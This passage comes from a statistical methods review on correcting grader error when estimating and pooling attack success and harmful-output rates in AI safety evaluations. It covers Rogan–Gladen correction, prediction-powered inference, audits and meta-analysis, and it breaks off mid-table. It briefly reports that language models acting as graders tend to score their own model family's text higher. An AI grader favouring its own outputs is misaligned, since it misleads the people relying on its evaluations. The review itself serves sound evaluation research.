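estimate = human mean + λ × (grader mean on unlabelled outputs − grader mean on labelled outputs).

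Suppose reviewers label a random 100 of the 500 outputs and find 54 harmful. The classifier flagged 31 of those 100 outputs (31%) and 111 of the other 400 (27.75%). The reviewed sample therefore seems to have a slightly higher share of harmful outputs than the rest, so the estimate should be a little below 54%. With λ = 0.53, it is 0.54 + 0.53 × (0.2775 − 0.31) = 0.523.

The grader's errors affect both grader means equally on average, so the difference between the means has an expected value of zero, and any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the unlabelled share of all outputs multiplied by the difference between the harmful shares of flagged and passed outputs. If 80% of outputs are unlabelled, and all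 31 flagged outputs in the sample are harmful, along with 23 of the 69 passed ones, λ = 0.8 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.53.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with an estimator based on the efficient influence function, which statisticians use to find the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. With yes-or-no labels, the analyst can compute this estimate by finding the harmful share of flagged outputs and of passed outputs in the labelled sample, then weighting them by the shares of all 500 outputs that the grader flagged and passed. In the example this is 28.4% × 1 + 71.6% × 1/3 = 52.3%, the same estimate as PPI++ gives.

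Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same large-sample variance for yes-or-no labels. PPI with λ = 1 has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen has an even larger one, unless the grader is perfect. The table applies their formulas to an evaluation of 500 outputs graded by the HarmBench classifier.

| Method | Human labels | Standard error when θ = 50% | Standard error when θ = 5% |
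|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,040 from another evaluation | 7.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 from this evaluation | 7.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 100 from this evaluation | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 100 from this evaluation | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 100 from this evaluation | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |

With the same 100 labels, Rogan–Gladen gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone, because it uses the 54 harmful outputs to estimate the grader's sensitivity but ignores that they were 54 out of 100. When the true rate is 5%, however, Rogan–Gladen with labels from another evaluation does about as well as PPI++ with 100 new labels, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both evaluations.

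Lee and colleagues worked out when a Rogan–Gladen correction has a smaller variance than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels, assuming unlimited grader labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854 for this to happen. At 0.90, the true rate must also be between 17% and 83%, and at 0.95, between 6% and 94%. Many safety results are below both ranges, although a grader with very few false alarms can do better at low rates. They tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of model comparisons.

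Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, each with 414 to 494 comparisons, and used a tenth of the human votes for calibration. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were useless because they covered most of the range from 0 to 1. But the conditions were hard, with fewer than 50 labels per calibration set and estimated J values between 0.14 and 0.46. On other Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues got 95% Rogan–Gladen intervals that were only 0.18 to 0.27 wide on average.

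So PPI++ is the better choice for a team that can label a random sample of its own evaluation. Someone combining published evaluations usually can't do that, and PPI fails when the labels come from a different evaluation. Suppose an analyst used Wan and colleagues' 1,040 labels for the 500-output evaluation. On the labelled outputs, the human mean would be 4.6% and the grader's mean would be 3.2%. PPI with λ = 1 would give 4.6% + (28.4% − 3.2%) = 29.8%, but the true rate is 50%.

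PPI needs the average gap between the grader's and the human labels to be the same in the labelled and unlabelled outputs, and that gap changes with the true rate. Rogan–Gladen needs only Se and Sp to be the same in both sets. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the evaluation's true rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's from 25% to 75%, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. Fiedler notes that analysts can therefore reuse one set of error rates for several models, as long as the grader behaves the same way on all of them.

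### Random audits

Reviewers may want to check some kinds of output more often than others. They can do this without biasing the result if they choose outputs at random with known probabilities. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend such an audit whenever there is a budget for human labels. It uses augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), which averages this quantity over all outputs:

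g + (R/φ)(Y − g).

Here g is a predicted probability that the output is positive, based on the grader's label and perhaps other features. φ is the probability that a person checks the output, R is 1 if a person did and 0 otherwise, and Y is the human label. Every output contributes its prediction. A checked output also contributes the prediction's error, multiplied by 1/φ because the output also represents similar ones that nobody checked.

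For example, a harmful output, whose correct label is 1, might have a prediction of 0.3 and a one-in-five chance of being checked by a reviewer. It contributes 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8 if checked and 0.3 otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.2 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1. With a prediction of 0.9, the contributions would be 1.4 and 0.9, and the average would still be 1. The audit is therefore unbiased even if the model of the grader's errors is wrong, and poor predictions only increase the variance. This requires that every output has some chance of being checked, that no output's prediction uses its own human label, and that the human labels are correct.

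To minimise the variance, reviewers would make φ proportional to √[g(1 − g)], within limits, so that they check most often where the prediction is least certain. For the HarmBench classifier at a true rate of 50%, almost every flagged output is harmful, but so are 31% of the passed ones. If reviewers can make 100 checks, about 8 would go to the 142 flagged outputs and 92 to the 358 passed ones. The standard error would be 3.8 points, compared with 4.2 for PPI++ with a simple random sample.

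Varying the probability that each output is checked may not be worth the effort. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, giving every output the same probability produced a variance only 7.7% above the ideal. Reviewers also have to learn the ideal probabilities from a pilot audit, which recovered almost none of that difference with 20,000 outputs and most of it with 500,000. Selecting outputs at random matters much more. In a simulation with four agents, audits with equal and unequal probabilities both kept the largest bias below 0.3 points.

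Reviewers also tend to watch the results as labels come in and stop when the interval looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating a nominal 95% interval after every output, up to 3,000 outputs. The intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a type of interval that remains valid however often someone looks, did so in 99.5%, but it was wider on average at the end.

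Some published audits oversample hard cases. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 responses: 341 on which the grader's five judgements were split, 197 on which it abstained, and 80 drawn at random from the unanimous ones. Precision in this sample was 0.85 and sensitivity 0.69, but the paper notes that these figures don't describe the full set. Weighting the responses could correct for the sampling if the number of unanimous responses is known. Each of the 80 would then represent many others, so one mistaken label among them could noticeably change the result.

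*Jev-as-a-Reward* makes this kind of correction to one stratum of its audit. It weights refusals by 0.945 and substantive answers by 0.055, their shares of the pool from which the researchers drew the sample. Such weights can greatly change the estimated rate of harmful answers. For example, if a sample were half refusals and half substantive answers, and 20% of the substantive answers but none of the refusals were harmful, the unweighted rate would be 10% and the weighted rate would be 1.1%.

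### Checking only the flagged outputs

Many teams have people check only the outputs that the grader flagged, because harmful outputs are rare among the rest. This gives the grader's precision. Multiplying the observed rate by precision removes the false alarms:

p × precision = θ·Se.

Multiplying the share of outputs that are flagged by the share of flags that are correct gives the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged. Apart from sampling error, this is a lower bound on the true rate, θ, and it equals θ only if the grader misses no harmful outputs. In the HarmBench example, 98.9% of flags are correct, so checking all 142 flagged outputs would lower the estimate from 28.4% to 28.1%, further from the true rate of 50%.

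*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies attack success rates by the grader's precision, the share of flagged outputs that annotators judged harmful, and reports the results as corrected. In one comparison, the attack with the highest uncorrected success rate had the lowest corrected one. This is good evidence that false alarms had inflated its score, but it doesn't show that the attack was the weakest. The grader may have missed different shares of the harmful outputs from each attack, and the annotators' labels can't measure this because they cover only flagged outputs.

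The product is harder to interpret when a request counts as a success if any of its responses is flagged. If 22% of flags are correct, and each is correct independently of the others, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, and one with ten has a 92% chance. The audit's researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request for this reason. But correct flags may be concentrated in a few requests. Suppose one request has 100 flagged responses, all harmful, and ten others have one each, all harmless. Precision is 91%, so multiplying it by the 11 flagged requests gives an estimate of about ten real successes, when there was only one.

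A grader's precision depends on the true rate, so precision measured in one evaluation is a poor estimate for another. The HarmBench classifier's precision would fall from 99% at a true rate of 50% to 83% at a true rate of 5%.

People can turn the lower bound into an estimate of the true rate by checking a random sample of the passed outputs. They multiply the harmful share of that sample by the share of all outputs that the grader passed, then add the result to the lower bound. If they check 300 passed outputs and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of passed outputs are harmful, which also gives an upper limit on the true rate.

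### When correction makes the error larger

Correction removes bias but adds variance, so it sometimes makes an estimate worse. In an evaluation of 500 outputs with a true rate of 5%, OpenAI Moderation flags 5.7% on average, with a typical error of 1.2 points from bias and sampling chance combined. Correction divides by J, which is only 0.23 for this grader, so it multiplies every sampling error by more than four. With Wan and colleagues' calibration data, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points. At a true rate of 50%, correction is clearly better, because the raw rate is 34 points too low, while the corrected rate has a standard error of 16 points.

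Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate has less bias than the raw one once the calibration set is large enough. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and half the calibration set is positive, the required number of labels is on the order of 2q/(2q − 1)², or about 3 when q = 0.9 and 110 when q = 0.55. Having that many labels doesn't make the corrected estimate reliable, because the proof covers only bias and the correction fails in the OpenAI Moderation example because of variance.

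Corrections can also make estimates other than rates worse. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated corrections for measurement noise in what appear to be correlation estimates. Each usable correction except the paper's own was worse than no correction by 0.10 or more in at least one setting. Bayesian shrinkage was worse than no correction in all but two settings.

The evidence on Bayesian methods is more favourable for rates. A Bayesian correction gives θ, Se and Sp each a probability distribution between 0 and 1 and updates all three with the data, so it can't produce estimates outside that range. Flor and colleagues compared it with Rogan–Gladen on their simulated data sets, with sensitivities and specificities from 60% to 100% and 50 to 5,000 calibration labels for each. The Bayesian estimate had slightly smaller errors overall, and its advantage was clearer when the Rogan–Gladen estimate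 had to be truncated.

The choice of interval mattered more than the choice of estimate. Four traditional intervals contained the true rate much less often than the nominal 95%, and three of them treat the grader's error rates as known. The Bayesian interval and the Lang–Reiczigel interval, which Lee and colleagues also use, both contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The Bayesian interval was slightly shorter.

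This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, the same distribution the method assumed. Safety evaluations of recent models mostly have true rates near zero, and with a weak grader this assumption pulls the estimate up. For example, if OpenAI Moderation's results pointed to a true rate of 5%, the Bayesian estimate would be roughly 7%. An analyst could instead assume that low rates are more likely, but with such a weak grader the estimate would depend heavily on that assumption.

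## How should corrected results be pooled?

An analyst can combine several evaluations by correcting each result and then averaging the corrected rates, or by fitting one model to all the counts at once. The first method needs little more than a spreadsheet. Fitting one model requires statistical software, but it works better when rates are low or when several evaluations share graders.

### Correct first, then average

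In the two-stage approach, the analyst applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each evaluation and calculates the variance of each corrected rate, including the uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The meta-analysis weights then use these larger variances instead of the ordinary ones.

The table does this for the four evaluations of 500 outputs with a true rate of 50%, using the calibration counts from Wan and colleagues. Every corrected rate is again exactly 50%.

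| Grader | Raw rate | Raw weight | Corrected standard error | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.1% | 20% | 4.1 points | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.9% | 20% | 3.1 points | 56% |
| HarmBench classifier | 28.4% | 24% | 7.4 points | 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 15.8% | 37% | 16.0 points | 2% |

Correction moves OpenAI Moderation from the largest weight in the pool to the smallest. Its corrected rate has a 95% interval from 19% to 81%, so it adds almost nothing to the pooled estimate. The common-effect estimate is 50%, with an interval from 45.5% to 54.5%, compared with 28.8% to 32.6% for the raw results. The new interval is wider but contains the true rate. After correction, the 2,000 graded outputs give about as much precision as 460 outputs with perfect labels.

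The weight of 2% applies only if the true rates don't vary between evaluations. If they had a standard deviation τ of 10 points, the random-effects weights would be 32%, 34%, 24% and 10%. An evaluation with a poor grader gets more weight when the true rates vary, because the random-effects model adds τ² to every evaluation's variance, which makes the weights more equal.

The example also treats the four calibrations as independent, although Wan and colleagues ran every grader on the same 1,040 responses, so all four sensitivities come from the same 48 harmful ones. If those 48 happened to include unusually many fake news articles, the estimated sensitivities of both the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation would be too low, and both corrected rates would be too high. The pooled standard error is 2.3 points if the calibrations are independent and would be 3.4 points if their errors were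 perfectly correlated. The right figure is probably between the two.

Inverse-variance weighting can also make the pooled estimate too low when rates are near zero. In the last section, Llama Guard 3 flagged 5 of 500 outputs, and the corrected rate was −1.1%. Suppose it flags 15 of 500 in a second evaluation, which has its own calibration set of the same size and the same measured error rates. The corrected rate is then +1.1%. The two evaluations have 20 flags in 1,000 outputs, about what false alarms alone would produce, so the pooled estimate should be close to zero. But the lower result has a smaller estimated variance and gets nearly twice the weight, so the pooled estimate is −0.4%. Replacing the −1.1% with 0 before pooling gives +0.4% instead. An analyst can avoid both errors by calculating the two variances at a common provisional rate and truncating only the final estimate.

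### When evaluations share a grader

Suppose two evaluations use the same grader and the analyst corrects both with the same calibration set. If the estimated sensitivity is too low, both corrected rates will be too high. Their covariance is

Cov(θ₁, θ₂) = [θ₁θ₂Var(Se) + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)Var(Sp)]/J²,

where Var(Se) and Var(Sp) are the sampling variances of the two estimated error rates. For two evaluations graded by the HarmBench classifier at a true rate of 50%, this gives a correlation of 0.76.

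Ignoring the correlation makes a pooled estimate look far too precise. Ten such evaluations would appear to have a pooled standard error of 2.3 points, when the correct figure is 6.5. Adding more such evaluations could never bring it below 6.4, because they all depend on the same 48 harmful responses. The weights would also be wrong. If an eleventh evaluation used Llama Guard 3, the first ten would get 64% of the total weight if all eleven were treated as independent, but only 18% once the covariance is included.

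Sharing a grader helps when comparing models. If a grader has the same error rates on models A and B, the corrected difference is (p_A − p_B)/J. The false-positive rate cancels, and any error in J affects the result only in proportion to the difference. With true rates of 50% and 40%, uncertainty in the HarmBench classifier's calibration adds a standard error of 1.3 points to the difference, compared with 6.4 points for the 50% rate alone. The total standard error of the difference is 5.1 points, whereas treating the two corrected rates as independent would give 9.6 points.

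This supports pooling differences instead of levels where each evaluation covers the same pair of models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes the evalstats software package, also favors pairwise comparisons, because comparing two systems on the same items cancels noise they share. The advantage disappears if the grader's error rates differ between the models.

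### One model for all the counts

The one-stage route never calculates a corrected rate for each evaluation. Instead, the analyst writes down how the counts could have arisen and estimates everything together. Let y_k be the number of outputs flagged in evaluation k (a count here, not a proportion), n_k the number graded, and g the grader that evaluation used. The model has four lines, where "~" means "follows the distribution":

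y_k ~ Binomial(n_k, p_k)

p_k = Se_g·θ_k + (1 − Sp_g)(1 − θ_k)

logit θ_k ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

a_g ~ Binomial(m₁, Se_g), b_g ~ Binomial(m₀, Sp_g)

The first line accounts for sampling variation. Each output has probability p_k of being flagged, so the number of flags varies around n_k·p_k. A count of zero causes no problem because the model uses the count itself, not a variance estimated from it.

The second line is the equation from the first section that converts a true rate into an observed one. The error rates have the subscript g because they belong to the grader, so two evaluations that use the same grader share one Se and one Sp. The model therefore accounts for the correlation between the two evaluations without a separate formula.

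The third line is the random-effects part. The logit of θ is log[θ/(1 − θ)], which can take any value while θ stays between 0 and 1, so the model can't produce a negative rate. The variance τ² describes differences between true rates, whereas in the raw random-effects model it also included differences between graders.

Converting μ from the logit scale to a rate gives the median true rate, which may be well below the mean. If μ corresponds to 5% and τ is 1, half of all evaluations have true rates below 5%, but the average true rate is about 7.3%. About 95% of evaluations have true rates between 0.7% and 27%. Anyone reporting "the pooled rate" from such a model needs to say whether it is the median or the mean.

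The fourth line adds the calibration set, in which the grader flagged a_g of m₁ truly harmful outputs and passed b_g of m₀ harmless ones. OpenAI Moderation flagged 13 of 48 and passed 947 of 992. Flor and colleagues point out that where no validation study exists, expert judgement could supply a probability distribution for each error rate instead, though the result then depends on that judgement.

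A Bayesian analyst also needs prior distributions for μ and τ. If all four evaluations in the example share one true rate, the two routes give nearly the same answer in large samples, so the extra work gains little. If the true rates may vary, four results provide little information about τ, and the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior for τ, so the analyst should try several priors.

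The third line can also include features of the evaluation, such as the model tested or the type of prompt, as predictors of the true rate. The second line accounts for the grader's errors.

In this model, the evaluations themselves provide information about the error rates, which can help or harm. The calibration set gives OpenAI Moderation's sensitivity with a standard error of 6.4 points. If the other three evaluations place the true rate near 50% and the fourth, which OpenAI Moderation graded, shares that rate, then the 79 flags in its 500 outputs give the sensitivity with a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is more precise than the calibration set's estimate.

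But if the fourth evaluation tested a safer model, the one-stage model could attribute part of the low count to poor sensitivity and overestimate the safer model's true rate. Analysts can check for this by comparing each grader's estimated Se and Sp with and without the evaluation counts. A large shift means that the counts are inconsistent with the calibration data, and analysts need to find out why.

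Some graders have several calibration sets, which usually give different error rates. Medical researchers pool validation studies of a diagnostic test with a bivariate model, which gives each study its own sensitivity and specificity and estimates how the two vary together. *MetaBayesDTA* (Cerullo, Sutton and colleagues, 2022) presents a web application that fits this model. In its example, pooling 13 studies of a questionnaire for detecting dementia gives a sensitivity of 0.91 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.95) and a specificity of 0.66 (0.55 to 0.77).

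The joint estimate matters because the two error rates are often correlated. The HarmBench classifier had both a higher sensitivity and a higher false-positive rate in Gao's data than in Wan and colleagues' data. Averaging the sensitivities and false-positive rates separately would allow combinations that neither study observed, such as a sensitivity of 0.97 with almost no false positives. With only two or three calibration sets, though, even the bivariate model would provide little information about how much the error rates vary.

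### Two precedents from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have pooled corrected rates across many studies, mostly by the two-stage route. In *Global prevalence and epidemiological dynamics of bovine ephemeral fever*, Payami, Aghighi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies of a viral disease of cattle and buffalo, and used laboratory-confirmed results from 16 countries in their models. Two of the four tests used in the studies detect antibodies, which show past exposure, and the other two detect the virus itself, which shows current infection. They kept the two kinds of result separate, as an analyst of safety evaluations would with compliance and plausible harm.

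The first stage applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each study, drawing sensitivity and specificity repeatedly from probability distributions so that the corrected rate reflected their uncertainty. The second stage fitted a hierarchical model to the corrected rates, with separate deviations for countries and species. This model left out the error rates because the first stage had already accounted for them.

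The corrected prevalence was 33.2% for antibodies and 24.1% for active infection. The paper's totals of tests and positives give raw shares of 32.3% and 23.5%, so correction seems to have raised each figure by about one point or less.

Payami and colleagues nonetheless say the adjustment explains why the 24.1% is so far below a conventional pooled estimate of 83.9% for PCR, the main test for current infection. Weighting is a likelier explanation. Two large surveys, in Iran and Israel, account for 93% of all PCR tests and found the virus in 7% and 40% of animals, respectively. Adding up the PCR counts gives 20.5% before any correction, while a random-effects model gives far more weight to small studies, many of them from outbreaks. The 83.9% may also be unreliable. The paper describes pooling on the logit scale, which can't produce an interval that extends below zero, but it reports an interval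 from −7.6% to 39.2% for sheep.

The second-stage model put active infection at 56%, with an interval from 27% to 87%. So changing the weighting more than doubled the estimate, while correcting for test errors hardly changed it. The choice of weighting also matters for safety evaluations. Weighting by the number of outputs estimates the rate across all pooled outputs, while weighting evaluations equally estimates the average rate per evaluation. If one developer's huge test set dominates the pool, these two figures could be very different even with perfect graders.

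*Prevalence of chlamydia, gonorrhoea, and trichomoniasis among male and female general populations* (Michalow, Hall and colleagues, 2025) pooled 614 results from 211 studies in sub-Saharan Africa. It corrected each result with published error rates for its type of test, then fitted a meta-regression with a random effect for each study and terms for year, region, sex, study population and, again, type of test. The regression predicts prevalence as measured by nucleic acid amplification, the most accurate of the common methods. Estimated prevalence among women in 2020 was 6.9% for chlamydia, 1.8% for gonorrhoea and 7.6% for trichomoniasis.

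The researchers repeated the analysis without the correction, and again with only nucleic acid test results, and described the 2020 estimates as consistent throughout. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that correction is unnecessary, because the regression already adjusted for test type and predicted what the most accurate test would find. That left little for the correction to change. Correction did raise the ratio between men and women for gonorrhoea and lower it for the other two infections.

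The coefficients for test type are more informative, because corrected results would not depend on the test if the correction had worked perfectly and the studies were otherwise alike. But corrected chlamydia rates from rapid antigen tests were 2.94 times those from nucleic acid tests (95% interval 1.76 to 4.92). For trichomoniasis, studies that used microscopy had corrected rates 1.61 times as high (1.14 to 2.29), although microscopy misses many infections.

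Michalow and colleagues warn that their adjustment may have overestimated prevalence, particularly for trichomoniasis. For example, if a test has no false positives and a sensitivity of 80%, but the analyst assumes 50%, the corrected rate is 1.6 times too high. In safety evaluations, an analyst can check for wrong error rates by adding grader type to the regression after correcting each result. A coefficient far from zero (or a ratio far from 1) suggests that the assumed error rates don't fit these outputs, though it could also mean that research groups chose different graders for different models.

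### Existing models of AI evaluations

There appears to be no published meta-analysis of attack success rates or refusal rates that adjusts for grader error, although the literature is scattered enough that one could have been overlooked. Hierarchical models of single evaluations exist, and some include the grader.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published two frameworks of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) models results in nested layers, with repeated attempts grouped within test items, items within subject areas, and areas within broader domains. Each attempt succeeds with some probability, and the logit of that probability is a sum of effects. The model estimates all layers together, so the estimate for an area with few items also draws on data from the other areas. This is called partial pooling, and the third line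 of the one-stage model does the same for evaluations. The basic HiBayES model has no equivalent of the second line, so it treats each recorded success or failure as correct.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) adds the grader as a variable in the statistical model. In its main example, a researcher and an automatic grader both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10, with 50 answers from each of two language models. The statistical model places each answer on a hidden continuous scale, which cut-points divide into the ten scores. An answer's position depends on who graded it and which language model wrote it. The results can then show that the automatic grader is stricter than the researcher and, separately, that one language model gives better answers than the other.

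Further terms can account for a grader that favours answers from its own model family, or for several graders of each type drawn from a common distribution. All the data are simulated, so the paper shows what the method can estimate, not how real graders behave.

Dubois and colleagues' grader effect is a shift along the scale. For yes-or-no labels, it has the same weakness as a coefficient for grader type in a meta-regression, because one number can't represent both misses and false alarms. An analyst who has human labels for the same outputs could fix this within the same kind of model:

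logit P(flag) = α_g + γ_g·h,

where h is 1 if the human label is "harmful" and 0 otherwise. Then α_g is the logit of the grader's false-positive rate, and α_g + γ_g is the logit of its sensitivity. These can go straight into the second line of the one-stage model.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) may be the closest published example for attack success. It tests models that accept images as well as text. Human raters scored the outputs, and any score above 1 on the harm scale counted as a success. The statistical model gives each prompt and each rater a random intercept, to allow for prompts that are easier than average and raters who are stricter than average. This keeps one strict rater from distorting a comparison. It doesn't correct an error that most raters share, because the intercepts are centred on the average rater, whose scores are assumed to be right.

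*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes even these simpler models as largely absent from AI evaluation practice. It finds that methods that ignore the layers in the data give biased estimates and can suggest false differences between AI models. Adding grader error would make the statistical models harder to fit and check, so most analysts will probably start with the two-stage route.

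### Regrading everything with one grader

Analysts who have the stored outputs can avoid much of this by running a single grader on all of them. This removes differences between graders and applies one criterion throughout. A statistical correction can do the latter only if all the calibration sets follow the same criterion.

In the example, grading with Llama Guard 3 would give 47.9% for each of the four sets of outputs, and grading with the HarmBench classifier would give 28.4%. Either way, the four results would be identical and I² would be zero, because they would all contain the same error. With the HarmBench classifier, the pooled interval would run from about 26% to 30%, and nobody could tell from the results that the true rate is 50%. Regrading therefore makes results comparable without correcting this shared error, and the choice of the common grader can determine the answer, as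 it would in the translation condition that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

Results can also remain incomparable after regrading if the common grader makes more mistakes on some models' outputs than on others'. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to score their own text higher. A common grader from one developer might therefore grade that developer's models differently, although this bias may not extend to judgements about harm. Regrading also can't change how the evaluations produced their outputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that two attacks swapped places in the ranking when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

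Regrading works best together with correction. The table shows the standard error of the pooled rate for the 2,000 outputs in the example.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Four graders, each corrected separately | 2.3 points |
| All regraded with Llama Guard 3, then corrected | 2.3 points |
| All regraded with the HarmBench classifier, then corrected | 6.7 points |
| 400 new human labels alone | 2.5 points |
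| 400 new human labels plus Llama Guard 3 on all outputs (PPI++) | 1.4 points |

The first three rows use only Wan and colleagues' calibration data. Regrading with the best grader and correcting the result is much simpler to explain than correcting four different graders, but it is only about as precise because the correction then depends on one grader's calibration.

The last row assumes that reviewers label 100 randomly chosen outputs from each evaluation. This is the best option in the table, and it doesn't require the grader's error rates to match those in an earlier study. Using the same grader for every evaluation also makes efficient use of the labels, since all 400 help to correct it. If the grader's errors seem to differ between evaluations, the analyst can apply PPI++ to each one separately, though the result will be somewhat less precise.

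The main obstacle is access to the outputs, because developers may be reluctant to release thousands of harmful ones, and some may contain private data. A developer could instead run an agreed-upon grader itself and publish the counts, or let an outside body do both.

### What an evaluation must publish

The calculations require at least six numbers for each grader and test condition: how many outputs it graded, how many it flagged, and the four cells of the two-by-two calibration table. An analyst can sometimes reconstruct the four cells from other figures, such as Gao's precision and sensitivity, but not from accuracy or κ alone. Deciding whether to pool a result takes more information.

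| What to publish | Why the pool needs it |
|---|---|
| Criterion of harm or refusal, with any cut-off on a scale | To keep different criteria apart |
| Unit of counting, attempts per request, and the rule for choosing which response to grade | To avoid mixing single-attempt and best-of-many rates |
| Counts graded and flagged, before correction, for each model and condition | To fit the model and avoid correcting twice |
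| Number of missing or unreadable verdicts, and how they were counted | To keep them from passing as safe outputs |
| Grader's name, version and full instructions | To match each evaluation to the right calibration data |
| All four calibration counts, separately for each model if possible | To estimate Se and Sp and their uncertainty |
| Where the calibration outputs came from and how reviewers chose them | To detect selection by the grader's verdict, and calibration sets that evaluations share |
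| Outputs with their labels, or access to them on request | To regrade or audit them |

Nguyen and colleagues also ask researchers to use the same number of responses for each method they compare and to report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. An analyst could plot those failures as a curve and read off the rate at whatever number of attempts the other evaluations used.

The size of the calibration set needed depends mostly on how many harmful outputs it contains. The evalstats package reports no statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, but that minimum can be too small. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing none, in which case it provides no information about sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 6 percentage points takes about 100 harmful outputs, which at that rate means labelling about 2,000 randomly chosen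 outputs. Reviewers can reach the same precision with far fewer labels by sampling flagged outputs at a higher rate, provided they also sample the passed ones and publish the probability of selection for each group.

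## Can error rates measured in one evaluation be used in another?

Someone who pools published results rarely has human labels for every evaluation, so most corrections use grader error rates measured elsewhere. The corrected rate depends heavily on where those error rates come from. In the running example, the HarmBench classifier flags 28.4% of outputs. Correcting this figure with the error rates from Wan and colleagues' data gives 50%. In Gao's data, the classifier caught more harmful outputs but also raised far more false alarms, and those error rates give a corrected rate of 15%.

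### What has to stay the same

Transport means using error rates measured on one set of outputs to correct results from another. It works if the grader's chance of flagging an output depends only on whether the output is truly harmful. Among harmful outputs, and among harmless ones, that chance must not vary with length, language, the model that wrote the output or the type of prompt. The proportion of outputs that are truly harmful can differ between the two sets.

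Lee and colleagues make this assumption because the same grader usually labels both sets under the same instructions. They acknowledge that the assumption could still fail if the texts differ in length, style or prompt type. *Studies of prevalence*, an article about disease surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic, warns that adjusting for a test's error rates is not always appropriate, because the people in the validation studies may differ from those in the survey.

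The correction requires only that the grader's average sensitivity and specificity be the same in both evaluations. For example, if a grader misses more harm in long outputs than in short ones, its sensitivity still carries over to a second evaluation as long as long outputs make up the same share of the harmful outputs in both.

### How large is the bias?

Let stars mark the grader's error rates in the target evaluation and zeros those in the calibration set. The expected observed rate in the target is

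p = θSe* + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp*).

The analyst calculates (p + Sp₀ − 1)/J₀. The true rate can be written as θ(Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)/J₀, and subtracting this from the analyst's result leaves

bias = [θ(Se* − Se₀) + (1 − θ)(Sp₀ − Sp*)]/J₀.

Ameur and colleagues prove that this error remains however many outputs the analyst grades and labels.

Wan and colleagues' separate counts for Llama 2 and Llama 3 provide a numerical case. OpenAI Moderation had a sensitivity of 0.318 and a specificity of 0.978 on Llama 2, and 0.231 and 0.931 on Llama 3. Suppose an analyst has human labels only for Llama 2 and uses them to correct the result for Llama 3, whose true rate is 5.0%. The bias is

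[0.05 × (0.231 − 0.318) + 0.95 × (0.978 − 0.931)]/0.296 = 0.040/0.296 = 0.135.

The corrected rate is therefore 18.5%, although the raw rate was 7.7%. The changes in the error rates contribute 4 points, and dividing by J₀ more than triples that amount. A small J₀ magnifies any mismatch between the two sets of error rates. With a J₀ of 0.9, the same changes would have caused a bias of 4.4 points.

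| Grader | Error rates from | Applied to | True rate | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | 4.2% | 4.4% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | 5.0% | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | 4.2% | 3.5% | −21.1% |

All four corrections made the result worse. Each calibration set contains only 22 or 26 harmful responses, so chance may explain some of the differences in sensitivity. But the harmful requests, the attack method and the human labeller were the same for both models.

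The two terms in the bias can add up or cancel. If the grader flags the target's outputs more readily, its sensitivity is higher there and its specificity lower, and both changes push the corrected rate up. If the target's outputs are easier to judge, sensitivity and specificity both rise, and the two terms partly cancel.

### Two models, one calibration set

Fiedler tested what happens when two models share a calibration set. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two language models then graded their reasoning with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. In the shared design, the analyst had reference labels only for Qwen's answers, as a team might when comparing a new model with one it already uses.

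The table gives J for each model and the accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen 2.5, in percentage points.

| Subject | Grader | J, Gemma 3 | J, Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw gap | Gap with shared calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
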